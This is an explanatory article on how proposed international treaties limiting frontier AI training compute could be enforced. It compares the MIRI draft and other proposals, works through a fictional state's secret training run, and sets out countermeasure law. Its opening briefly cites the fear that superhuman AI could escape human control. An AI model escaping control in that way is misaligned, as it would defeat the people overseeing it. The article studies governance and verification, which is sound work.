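# Enforcement clauses and collective measures in international agreements on frontier AI training

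## What would an agreement on AI training restrict, and what counts as enforcing it?

Under an international treaty on frontier AI training, states would promise not to train AI models with more than an agreed amount of computation. Researchers have drafted such treaties mostly because they fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control, though they also worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons and war. Drafters have to decide what happens when a party breaks the treaty. They can list the steps that the other parties may take together against the violator, or they can leave those steps out and rely on inspections, on the parties' ability to agree on a response at the time, and on each side's power to stop complying in return.

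### Training runs and their size

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During the run, chips feed text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and change the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of words gives the model its abilities. A frontier run is at or near the largest scale of its time and uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

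Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. By a common rule of thumb, the total is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each token requires about two operations per weight to predict the next token and four to correct the weights. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP.

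An inspector can estimate this measure before the model exists, which gives it a large advantage in a treaty over any test of what a model can do. It also depends on resources that are hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that limits on training are practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised and a frontier run needs thousands of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the paper, which contains a full draft treaty, in November 2025. MIRI is a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

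The draft sets two compute thresholds for training runs. It forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and the treaty's authorities monitor them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

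If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, a thousand of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, while 16 would need about five years. The cap on unmonitored chips therefore protects the upper threshold well, but it does little for the lower one, because 16 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. For runs of that size, the treaty would depend on developers reporting their own training.

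The limits are strict by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The treaty would leave existing models in use but stop anyone from repeating the training runs that produced them.

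FLOP is still only a proxy for danger, and nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. Algorithms and data also improve each year, so a run at 10^24 FLOP some years from now would produce a more capable model than the same run today. Scher and colleagues accept this, so their draft also restricts some research and lets a technical body revise the thresholds. That is sensible, but changing the thresholds makes enforcement harder, because a party can more easily claim to have misread them.

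### Why a worried state might not stop alone

A government that fears the results of these runs could forbid them at home. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, with no hold over anyone else, they estimate that another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but whatever the exact figures, a state that stops alone gives up the economic and military benefits of better AI and remains exposed to most of the danger. US policy already reflects this worry. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*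 (2026).

How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on what governments want most. Suppose two states can each stop or continue training. In what game theorists call an assurance game, each state most wants both to stop, and continues only because it suspects that the other will. Good evidence that the other has stopped may then be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each most wants to continue while the other stops. Evidence that the other has stopped won't restrain it, so something has to make cheating worse for it than complying.

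A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own citizens, is in an assurance game, but one that thinks the danger is small and the advantage large is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it signs the same treaty. Leaders' views can differ greatly from MIRI's. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that in November 2026 President Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". Governments also change during the life of a treaty.

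### From rule to response

Punishment, which is what people often mean by "enforcement", comes late in a chain of steps. A treaty first needs a rule. Then someone has to verify compliance by collecting and assessing evidence on whether the parties keep the rule. A treaty body has to make a finding of non-compliance, a formal decision that a party has broken its obligations. The other parties have to choose a response and carry it out. Finally, the violator needs a way to return to good standing.

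Much of the enforcement happens inside countries. Under the MIRI draft, each party promises not to conduct forbidden training runs or allow them in its jurisdiction, so if a company breaks the rules, its own government should stop it. Enforcement between states begins when that government breaks the rules itself or ignores a company's violation.

Suppose a company in Ruritania, a fictional party to the treaty, declares a training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the ceiling, and inspectors monitor it to the end. With the government's knowledge, the company then copies the weights to a secret site with 2,000 H100s and trains the model further in two stages of 8 × 10^23 FLOP each. At the speed assumed above, the secret training takes 23 days. It brings the model's total training compute to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what the treaty allows.

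The rule may already be too loose. Ruritania can argue that these were three runs, each under the limit. The MIRI draft closes part of this gap with a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of a model after its main run. Ruritania could then argue that the main run had never ended. It would still have to explain the secret site, but admitting a reporting failure gets a party in much less trouble than admitting that it trained a forbidden model.

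Verification fails if nobody notices the site in time or if the evidence remains ambiguous. Another state's intelligence service may detect an unexplained draw of electricity. It can then infer that chips are running, and perhaps how many, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

Even if the evidence is good, the state that holds it may refuse to show it for fear of exposing an informant. The treaty body then has to make its finding on the word of that state, which is Ruritania's main rival. If the body decides by unanimity and Ruritania or a close ally sits on it, there will be no finding. Inspectors acting in good faith may also stop short of a finding and report only that they could not confirm what the chips were doing.

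A finding that Ruritania broke the agreement doesn't commit the other parties to act. Some sell to Ruritania, some rely on it for their defence, and each would rather the others bore the losses from cutting off trade. They may take months to decide, while Ruritania needed 23 days to finish its training run. Even if every party joins in, sanctions that start after the run has finished may punish the government and deter later runs, but the model will still exist.

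A state that has trained a forbidden model will struggle to prove that it has returned to compliance. It could destroy a forbidden missile in front of inspectors, but a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Ruritania could delete the model on camera and keep a hidden copy. The other parties could insist on lasting extra inspections or the surrender of chips, which would at least limit what Ruritania could do with that copy. Ruritania gains nothing by cooperating if they offer no way to return to good standing, but if the terms are too lenient, the next violator can factor them into its plans.

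### Clause, referral or silence

Treaties handle the last links of the chain, from the decision onwards, in three ways.

An explicit enforcement clause specifies who may respond to a violation, by what procedure and with which measures. In the Ruritanian case, it might read: "If the council finds that a party has trained a model above 10^24 FLOP, the other parties shall stop exporting AI chips to it until the council finds that it has returned to compliance." The word "shall" makes the sanction an obligation the parties owe one another. "May" would only permit the sanction, but that permission can be useful because a trade cut-off might otherwise breach another treaty between the same states. The phrase "collective measures" comes from a permissive clause of this kind in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

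Under referral, the treaty body or a party with a complaint brings the case to the United Nations Security Council or General Assembly, which decides how to respond. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, allows its parties to complain to the Security Council. The Council can order sanctions that bind every state, and it can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a decision.

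A treaty can also set out obligations, inspections and a duty to consult without specifying what happens if a party breaks it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, names no penalty for violations. The other parties to such a treaty still have some remedies under general international law. These include countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally be unlawful but are permitted in response to another state's earlier unlawful act. The treaty leaves open which remedies the parties will use and whether they will use them together.

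Agreements can combine these approaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for both referral and collective measures, and cases from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection system have reached the Security Council through another legal text.

Whichever model a treaty follows, the possible responses are much the same. From mildest to harshest, the other parties could:

1. ask Ruritania for an explanation by a fixed date;
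2. require more inspectors, sensors or reports at its computing sites;
3. declare publicly that it has broken the agreement;
4. suspend its rights under the treaty, such as its vote or its access to shared technology;
5. order it to halt AI work that other parties may continue, or to give up chips;
6. refuse visas to the people responsible and freeze their assets;
7. restrict trade, first in chips and the machines that make them, then more widely;
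8. disable the secret site with a cyberattack;
9. destroy it with a military strike.

The order is approximate, since a ban on chip exports may do more harm than a cyberattack that delays Ruritania by a week. The measures in the MIRI draft range from added monitoring to force as a last resort.

Reciprocity, in which the other parties respond to a violation by suspending the same obligation themselves, has no obvious place on the list. It needs no vote and no money. It works well in a trade agreement, where one side raises a tariff and the other raises one in return. In an agreement on AI training, the states that feared large runs would start their own. The threat might deter Ruritania, but carrying it out would restart the race that the treaty is meant to prevent.

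### Politics in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no known agreement between states limits the size of training runs. The closest American document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September ("super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is between companies and the US government, and no other state is a party to it. It is voluntary and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

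The United States and China are talking about AI, but so far not about limits. They held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as promising it "in November 2026". The Taiwanese outlet UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as the 27th. It is unclear whether the two sides met that day, or whether they discussed verification or enforcement.

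Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he mentioned the incident channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such exchanges could build habits that a later treaty would need, but none of them sets a limit that a party could break.

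Trump and Xi Jinping reached one understanding that resembles a rule when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in a television interview that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major.

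The two governments also differ over where rules should come from. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. When asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough of a framework for the world, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wants the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

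The United States already uses one of the harsher measures on the list without a treaty. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in third countries. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) cites reports that the latest restrictions have slowed some Chinese models, and describes Chinese technology companies that expect to rely more on domestic chips. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may still buy under licence. A chip cut-off can hurt, but it is a weak threat against a country that has already lost most of its supply and is learning to do without the rest, unless the treaty first restores something that the other parties could take away again.

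## What do the draft AI agreements say about violations?

The MIRI draft would tie access to AI chips to membership. Parties could keep their large clusters, subject to monitoring, while states outside the agreement would get no access to chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A party that violated the agreement could therefore lose a good deal of computing power.

Three other texts are detailed enough to compare. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shares its structure and much of its wording with the MIRI draft. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out an early treaty centered on a ban on AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to train. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield,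 Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional" treaty, which would let developers train large models under supervision and require states to pause the work only if auditors judged the risk unacceptable.

### A complaint against Ruritania

Suppose Ruritania's main rival discovers the secret site of 2,000 H100s on the tenth day of the 23-day training run. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, any party may raise a concern about possible non-compliance or even an ambiguous situation. The rival notifies Ruritania and informs both the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, and the Executive Council, the political body, which at first consists of the United States and China. Ruritania has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

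Scher and colleagues borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. They halved the time because AI advances quickly, and they suspect that even five days may be too long. The Ruritania example supports their suspicion. At the speed assumed earlier, the site performs about 7 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so it exceeds the draft's ceiling on post-training within a day and a half. During the five days Ruritania has to reply, the site can perform more than three times the permitted amount.

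If the explanation doesn't satisfy the rival, the rival can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council may have the technical body collect documents, hold closed sessions with experts and recommend a settlement. The Council may also approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Ruritania must then open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people or vehicles that leave. Ruritania and its rival both have to approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

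These rules work better for chips than for models. Ruritania would struggle to empty a data centre in a day unnoticed, but it could copy a 140-gigabyte model to another site in about 20 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and searching the cars would not reveal the copy. An inspection could stop the training and show that it had taken place without establishing where the trained model had gone.

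The rival doesn't have to wait for Ruritania's reply, because Article X allows any party with credible information to request a challenge inspection. If the Council approved the request the same day, inspectors could enter on the eleventh day of the run. The longer route through Article XI would get them there on the sixteenth day at the earliest, which would still be in time. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council, so its members could debate until the run was over.

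If the Council determines that Ruritania has broken the agreement, Article XI gives it four responses. It can:

1. require additional monitoring of Ruritania's AI activities, or further restrictions on them;
2. require Ruritania to give up AI hardware;
3. call for sanctions;
4. recommend that the parties take "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures such as sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes.

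The most detailed draft available creates no duty to sanction a party that violates it. The article provides that the Council "can" take such actions, so it doesn't have to respond at all. If it does, "require" places an obligation on Ruritania, but "call for" and "recommend" leave the other parties free to do nothing. Article IX does oblige every party to penalise individuals who carry out forbidden research, and to do so severely enough to deter them.

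Article XI also doesn't specify which response applies to which violation. A party that retaliates against a whistleblower faces the same four possible responses as one that trains a forbidden model. The draft sets no standard of proof for finding a violation, but it makes intent easier to establish by presuming that unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence. A party couldn't excuse itself by claiming that it only wanted a better translation system. This presumption avoids a long dispute about intentions, but it puts a careless breach of the threshold in the same category as a deliberate attempt to build the most dangerous system possible.

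The draft's Article XI also sets no condition for ending sanctions or extra monitoring. Protective Actions, by contrast, must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, or once the violator has verifiably surrendered the chips.

### Who else would respond, and how?

If Anyone Builds It has the same Article XI as the MIRI draft, including the 36-hour and five-day periods. The main difference is the council that applies it, which has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and makes findings by majority. The MIRI draft's Council needs consensus, so neither the United States nor China could face a finding that it opposed.

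The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* also covers cases where no violation has been found but inspectors can't tell what a cluster of chips is doing, even if they suspect nothing in particular. The operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors verify that they stay off. This may be the most useful enforcement provision in any of the drafts, because it puts the burden of resolving uncertainty on the party that can do so, and nobody has to accuse a government of cheating. However, it applies to declared facilities and would do little about a secret site.

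Miotti relies on governments to stop their own developers. Each government would have to prepare an emergency plan and test it regularly, to show that it could halt a training run just before or immediately after the run crossed the threshold. It would also have to report to the Security Council any "individual or group" it suspected of developing highly dangerous AI. That wording suits a company or laboratory better than a government that is itself the violator. Parties would also have to report suspected non-compliance with the treaty, but the text does not specify to whom. States would settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice.

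The treaty sets no penalty for states. Its parties would later negotiate about an international agency to verify compliance and ensure enforcement. The treaty also has no provision on non-parties, which is more awkward because two ratifications would bring it into force. The United States and China could start alone, but so could two states with no AI industry and no influence over countries that have one.

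Under the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would set the compute threshold and examine models above it during development. If they find an unacceptable risk, the state must ensure that development pauses. The review also points out that an institute may have the access and security clearance it needs only for models developed in its own country. A state's own institute might therefore judge that state's models, and the other parties would have to accept the result. Scholefield and colleagues suggest international inspections to reduce the suspicion this would cause, but they list no penalty for a state that lets development continue despite an unacceptable risk. Their proposal is a list of recommended provisions, and a full treaty might well add a penalty.

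| Draft | Who finds a violation? | Measures named | Non-parties | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Executive Council, by consensus | More monitoring or restrictions, surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, recommendation of Protective Actions | Denied AI chips; Protective Actions may apply | 12 months' notice; must give up or disable hardware |
| If Anyone Builds It | 15-member Executive Council, by majority | Same as MIRI | Same as MIRI | Same as MIRI |
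| Miotti | Nobody yet; states report suspected developers to the Security Council | None against a state | Silent | Six months' notice with reasons; may keep hardware |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes judge models; nobody named to judge states | Pause in a model's development | Silent | Silent |

### Staying out and getting out

Under the two drafts linked to MIRI, a state that stayed outside the treaty would still face its restrictions. In *If Anyone Builds It*, the agency would by default refuse any sale of AI chips or chipmaking machines to a non-party. It would by default approve chip sales between parties. Sales of chipmaking machines between parties have no presumption of approval, because the agency must first assess whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. This precaution is sensible because an export ban has little effect on a state that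 makes its own chips.

Article XV lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a condition that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The party must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under that convention. During those months, it must cooperate in certifying that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also place its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster above the 16-H100 limit under control approved by the Council, or make them permanently unusable.

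Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal provisions they readily found in earlier treaties. They worry that one departure could set off others, and they want to reduce the need for force against a state that has left. Ruritania would still be a party during the notice period, so refusing to surrender its chips would be a violation that the Council could handle under Article XI. Once the period ended, the coalition would have to rely on export controls, ordinary sanctions and Protective Actions.

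The clause requires the most of a government when it has the least reason to comply, because a state that leaves to build superintelligence needs the hardware it is supposed to surrender. It might refuse, or train in secret during the 12-month notice period, which is long enough for more than a dozen runs of the length in the Ruritanian example. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may fail here, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

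They describe stronger arrangements that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently. Chips could require regular approval from several parties to keep working, so if a state left, the others could disable its chips by withholding approval. Countries could also place important computing facilities in third states, which could confiscate them. These methods have a great advantage over Article XV because they wouldn't depend on the departing state's goodwill. But every party would have to trust its rivals not to use the switches during an unrelated dispute over Taiwan or tariffs.

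Miotti's draft treaty has much looser conditions for withdrawal. A state must give six months' notice and explain which events have endangered its interests, but it keeps its chips. A government caught breaking the compute cap could use this process to leave the treaty.

### Could the chips enforce the rules?

A treaty might need fewer penalties if forbidden training runs could not start. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of technical and legal controls that would block training above a threshold. The paper compares this to taxation, where employers withhold income tax before paying wages and the tax authority can still recover unpaid tax later. For AI, the preventive controls would include limits built into chips, licences that chips require, and checks on buyers. If someone got past these,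 regulators could seize illegal chips and fine data centres.

Ruritania's 2,000 chips might stop working when their licence ran out, and no one would have to persuade a dozen governments to cut off trade. Someone would still have to decide whether to renew the licence, so the political argument over whether Ruritania had cheated would happen earlier. That would be an improvement, because inaction by the other parties would then hurt Ruritania instead of helping it.

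However, Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of their mechanisms, especially those that require changes to hardware, cannot yet be deployed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more critical of international compute proposals in general, arguing that they depend on tools, such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of compliance, that do not yet exist at a standard governments could rely on. Even after engineers develop these tools, older chips without them will remain in use for some time. For now, a treaty that relied on hardware alone would be enforceable mainly against people who use chips with these controls and don't tamper with them.

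### Why write the harshest measures down?

Scher and colleagues concede that a treaty might not need to mention Protective Actions. Similar agreements often leave such measures implicit, and a state that felt gravely threatened might use them regardless of the text. They don't make the same concession about sanctions, which the draft names.

Scher and colleagues chose explicit text because they regard deterrence as essential to the agreement and think it works better when states know what to expect. Explicit text also lets them limit the use of force. A state that takes a Protective Action must have credible evidence, keep the action proportionate, and publish its target and the conditions for stopping. The Council reviews the action afterwards. The short deadlines in Article XI are also meant to limit force. Scher and colleagues hope that a frightened government will wait for a ruling if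 it can expect one within days, though they accept that no treaty can make it wait.

The argument about limits is stronger than the one about deterrence. If a state bombed a data centre under a treaty that didn't mention enforcement measures, the other parties would have no agreed terms by which to judge the attack. Under the draft, Ruritania would know which measures the Council might recommend but not whether anyone would carry them out, so listing the measures makes the threat clearer but not much more credible.

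One proposal aims to close that gap with an agreement designed for middle powers, countries with some influence but little chance of winning a race to superintelligence. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population, even if neither the United States nor China had joined. It would specify red lines for AI development and attach a penalty to each. All members would impose the penalties together, and these would range from stricter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.

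Here, written penalties are meant to commit the members to acting together as much as to deter a violator. A single middle power that sanctioned the United States or China would invite painful retaliation. If all the members had to act at once, the retaliation would be spread across the group, and none could wait for the others to go first. They might not keep that promise, because the first embargo against a superpower would cost their own exporters a great deal, and the superpower would have a strong incentive to offer some of them a separate deal.

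The main political argument against stated penalties is that they could deter states from joining. A government that signs a treaty of unlimited duration can't know who will lead the other parties in twenty years. It may fear a false accusation, or a rival that uses sanctions to damage its industry. In the MIRI draft, the Director-General can also tighten compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without the Council's approval, so a government might worry about breaking a rule that had changed the week before. States with ambitious AI programmes would have the most to fear, and the treaty needs them to join. If harsh clauses drove them away, a milder treaty that they were willing to sign would do more good.

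Scher and colleagues take this kind of objection seriously elsewhere in the draft. They allow less intrusive monitoring of sensitive military and intelligence data centres, partly to make the agreement more palatable. They also describe starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full treaty in stages, so that governments could gain some experience of working with one another before accepting any penalties.

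How much the objection counts against the MIRI draft depends on the state. A small country wouldn't escape by refusing to sign, since it would lose access to chips and might face Protective Actions anyway. The United States and China, by contrast, could each block a finding against itself under Article XI. But Article XII allows a party to take Protective Actions without a prior finding, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if the action meets the treaty's conditions. This is probably the clause most likely to sink the treaty, because an American president would have to ask the Senate to accept that China might one day lawfully sabotage a data centre in Virginia.

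*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) offers a more optimistic reason to leave enforcement out. It treats the race to superintelligence as an assurance game. If leaders understood that the race endangered all of them, the prospect of war with their rivals "may be enforcement enough", and a treaty would probably need no enforcement provisions. This argument still relies on a penalty, the fear of war, though the treaty would not state it. It also depends on leaders recognizing the danger, but Scher and colleagues want force available as a last resort because some governments may wrongly see superintelligence as an opportunity.

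Penalties may not be the main obstacle at present. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) summarises an argument from Chatham House, a British think tank, that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. On this view, until then private companies hold the data on what their models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions lack the power to enforce them. Scher and colleagues, in a July 2026 conference paper, agree that the political will for their treaty is missing, but they want a text ready for when that changes. In a crisis, though, governments might adopt whatever clauses were available, including some they would have questioned in calmer times.

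Trade could also make a penalty easier to accept. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify states that met its standards. To keep their certificates, states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A country that broke the rules could then lose part of its market without anyone organising separate sanctions. The restriction would also give outsiders a reason to join. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives for an AI agreement. The scheme would be much less effective against the United States or China, because other members would be reluctant to give up their markets.

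## What may states do to a violator if the treaty is silent?

Miotti's draft sets no penalty for a state that breaks the compute cap, but the other parties would still have some remedies under general international law, which apply to the breach of any treaty. Many appear in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its Articles are not a treaty, but international courts and trade panels often rely on them as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their settled practice.

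Drafters can replace most of these rules. As the International Law Commission explains in its commentary, states may agree that breaking an obligation will have only certain consequences. Article 55 gives such special rules priority over the general rules, which apply if the treaty is silent.

### Unfriendly acts and countermeasures

A state that wants to respond to a violation can start with retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. It can recall its ambassador, end voluntary aid or cancel a joint research programme. It could do these things even without a violation, so it doesn't need a treaty clause or a finding of non-compliance. An embargo also counts as retorsion if the target has no legal right to the trade.

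An AI treaty could create such a right by accident. If it promised chips to every party without making the promise conditional on compliance, a party that stopped supplying Ruritania would be breaking the treaty too, unless it had another justification.

The usual justification is that the step is a countermeasure, which Article 22 excuses if it meets the conditions in Articles 49 to 54.

Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only to make the violator stop and repair the damage, not to punish it. The measures must target the violator alone, be temporary and, as far as possible, allow the suspended obligations to resume later. A halt to chip deliveries easily meets these conditions. Freezing the violator's money also meets them, but giving it away is much harder to justify. *Countermeasures of others* notes the extensive debate over a proposal to transfer Russian assets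 to Ukraine as a countermeasure. Opponents object that a state can't restore money that someone else has spent.

Article 53 requires countermeasures to end once the violator has met its obligations. This rule suits AI training poorly, because a secret run may end before anyone responds. The International Law Commission allows countermeasures to continue until the violator has also made reparation, because otherwise a state could escape them by finishing quickly. For Ruritania, reparation would presumably include deleting the model. Nobody could verify the deletion, so the parties might argue for years about whether the measures had to be lifted. A fixed penalty, such as five years without new chips, would be easier to administer, but as a countermeasure it would become unlawful if Ruritania complied in the second year.

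Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be proportionate, meaning commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the violation and the rights involved. Courts consider more than the losses on each side. In a 1978 arbitration, France had refused to let Pan Am switch to a different-sized plane in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States had responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this more severe measure because they considered the principle at stake as well as the money. In 1997, by contrast, the International Court of Justice rejected Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube in response to Hungary's abandonment of a joint dam project. Hungary had broken a treaty, but the diversion deprived it of its fair share of the river.

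The injury from a training run is difficult to measure. A new model may have harmed nobody by the time the other parties respond, yet some of them may believe that it could kill everyone. Ruritania would count only the damage so far, while its rivals would include the danger. Cutting off Ruritania's supply of chips would be easier to justify than banning its fruit, because a response in the same field as the violation is more likely to seem proportionate.

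Article 52 requires the injured state to demand compliance, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate before it acts. Ruritania could use the warning to move its money abroad or stockpile chips. The article therefore allows urgent measures without prior notice of the decision, and the Commission's examples include a temporary asset freeze. If the violation has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions, the injured state must suspend its countermeasures as long as the violator cooperates with the court.

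Article 50 forbids the threat or use of force as a countermeasure, so a strike on the secret site would need another legal basis. The article also protects fundamental human rights, diplomats and any procedure the states have agreed on for settling the dispute.

A state that makes an honest mistake about the facts gets no protection. In the Commission's words, it "acts at its peril". If the chips at Ruritania's secret site turned out to be running an old model to answer customers' questions, states that had broken trade obligations in response would owe Ruritania compensation. This risk is serious when the evidence is secret or ambiguous.

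Even a state with a real grievance may find the defence hard to use. Mexico taxed soft drinks that contained sweeteners other than cane sugar, which hurt American producers of corn syrup. It argued that it was responding to American violations of the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2007, one tribunal rejected the defence because the tax was not meant to induce American compliance and was not proportionate. A year later, another tribunal rejected it because the United States was not a party to the case, so the tribunal could not decide whether it had broken the agreement. The second tribunal also held that the agreement gave investors rights of their own, which a countermeasure against their government could not remove.

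### May uninjured states join in?

The right to take countermeasures belongs to an "injured" state. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the violator owed the obligation to it individually. If the violator owed the obligation to a group of states, a member is injured when the breach specially affects it or radically changes the situation of every member except the violator with respect to keeping the obligation.

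Under Article 48, other members of the group may still demand that the violator stop. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures", but the Articles don't settle whether these include countermeasures.

In a critique for the *New York University Law Review*, Kaplan writes that the Commission dropped a provision recognising and regulating collective countermeasures, which left their legality uncertain. The Commission thought there was too little state practice to support a rule. It listed six cases between 1978 and 1998, mostly involving Western governments, and even those governments were sometimes unsure of their legal position. During the Kosovo crisis in 1998, Britain first planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that their aviation agreement required before banning its flights, but then banned them immediately, saying that President Milosevic had forfeited the notice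 period "on moral and political grounds". Yugoslavia called the ban unlawful.

*Neutral rights and collective countermeasures for erga omnes violations* finds that groups of states have since increasingly imposed collective measures in place of the Security Council, especially after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law*, still considers the evidence for a legal right to impose them insufficient, though she sees support growing.

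Governments disagree even about whether a state may take countermeasures on behalf of a victim that asks for help. *Collective Cyber Countermeasures* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) quotes a statement by New Zealand that was open to this against cyberattacks "in limited circumstances". According to Schack, Canada concluded in 2022 that state practice did not yet support collective cyber countermeasures. States are unlikely to find it easier to agree about a forbidden training run that has not yet hurt anyone than about a cyberattack with an obvious victim.

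### Suspending the treaty

The parties could also stop performing the AI treaty. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A forbidden training run would clearly qualify, and refusing an inspection probably would too, because a limit on training means little if nobody can check compliance. A report that arrived two days late would not qualify.

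If the United States and China had a treaty with no other parties, either could suspend or end it after a material breach by the other. With more parties, Article 60 distinguishes three situations. The other parties can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator or altogether. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party can suspend its own obligations towards everyone if the treaty is the kind in which a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" with respect to further performance.

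The Commission's examples of this last kind include disarmament treaties and nuclear-free zones, in which each party holds back because the others do. A training limit looks similar, since a government that stops while a rival secretly continues may end up weaker and no safer.

The safety case for the treaty complicates this, because if large runs are dangerous whoever conducts them, Ruritania's violation gives nobody else a good reason to start one. In that way the limit resembles a human rights treaty, since one government's use of torture doesn't change another's reasons to abstain. But the special rule depends on whether the parties made their restraint conditional on one another's. A major power is unlikely to accept a ceiling that binds it even when others break theirs, even if it also fears its own models.

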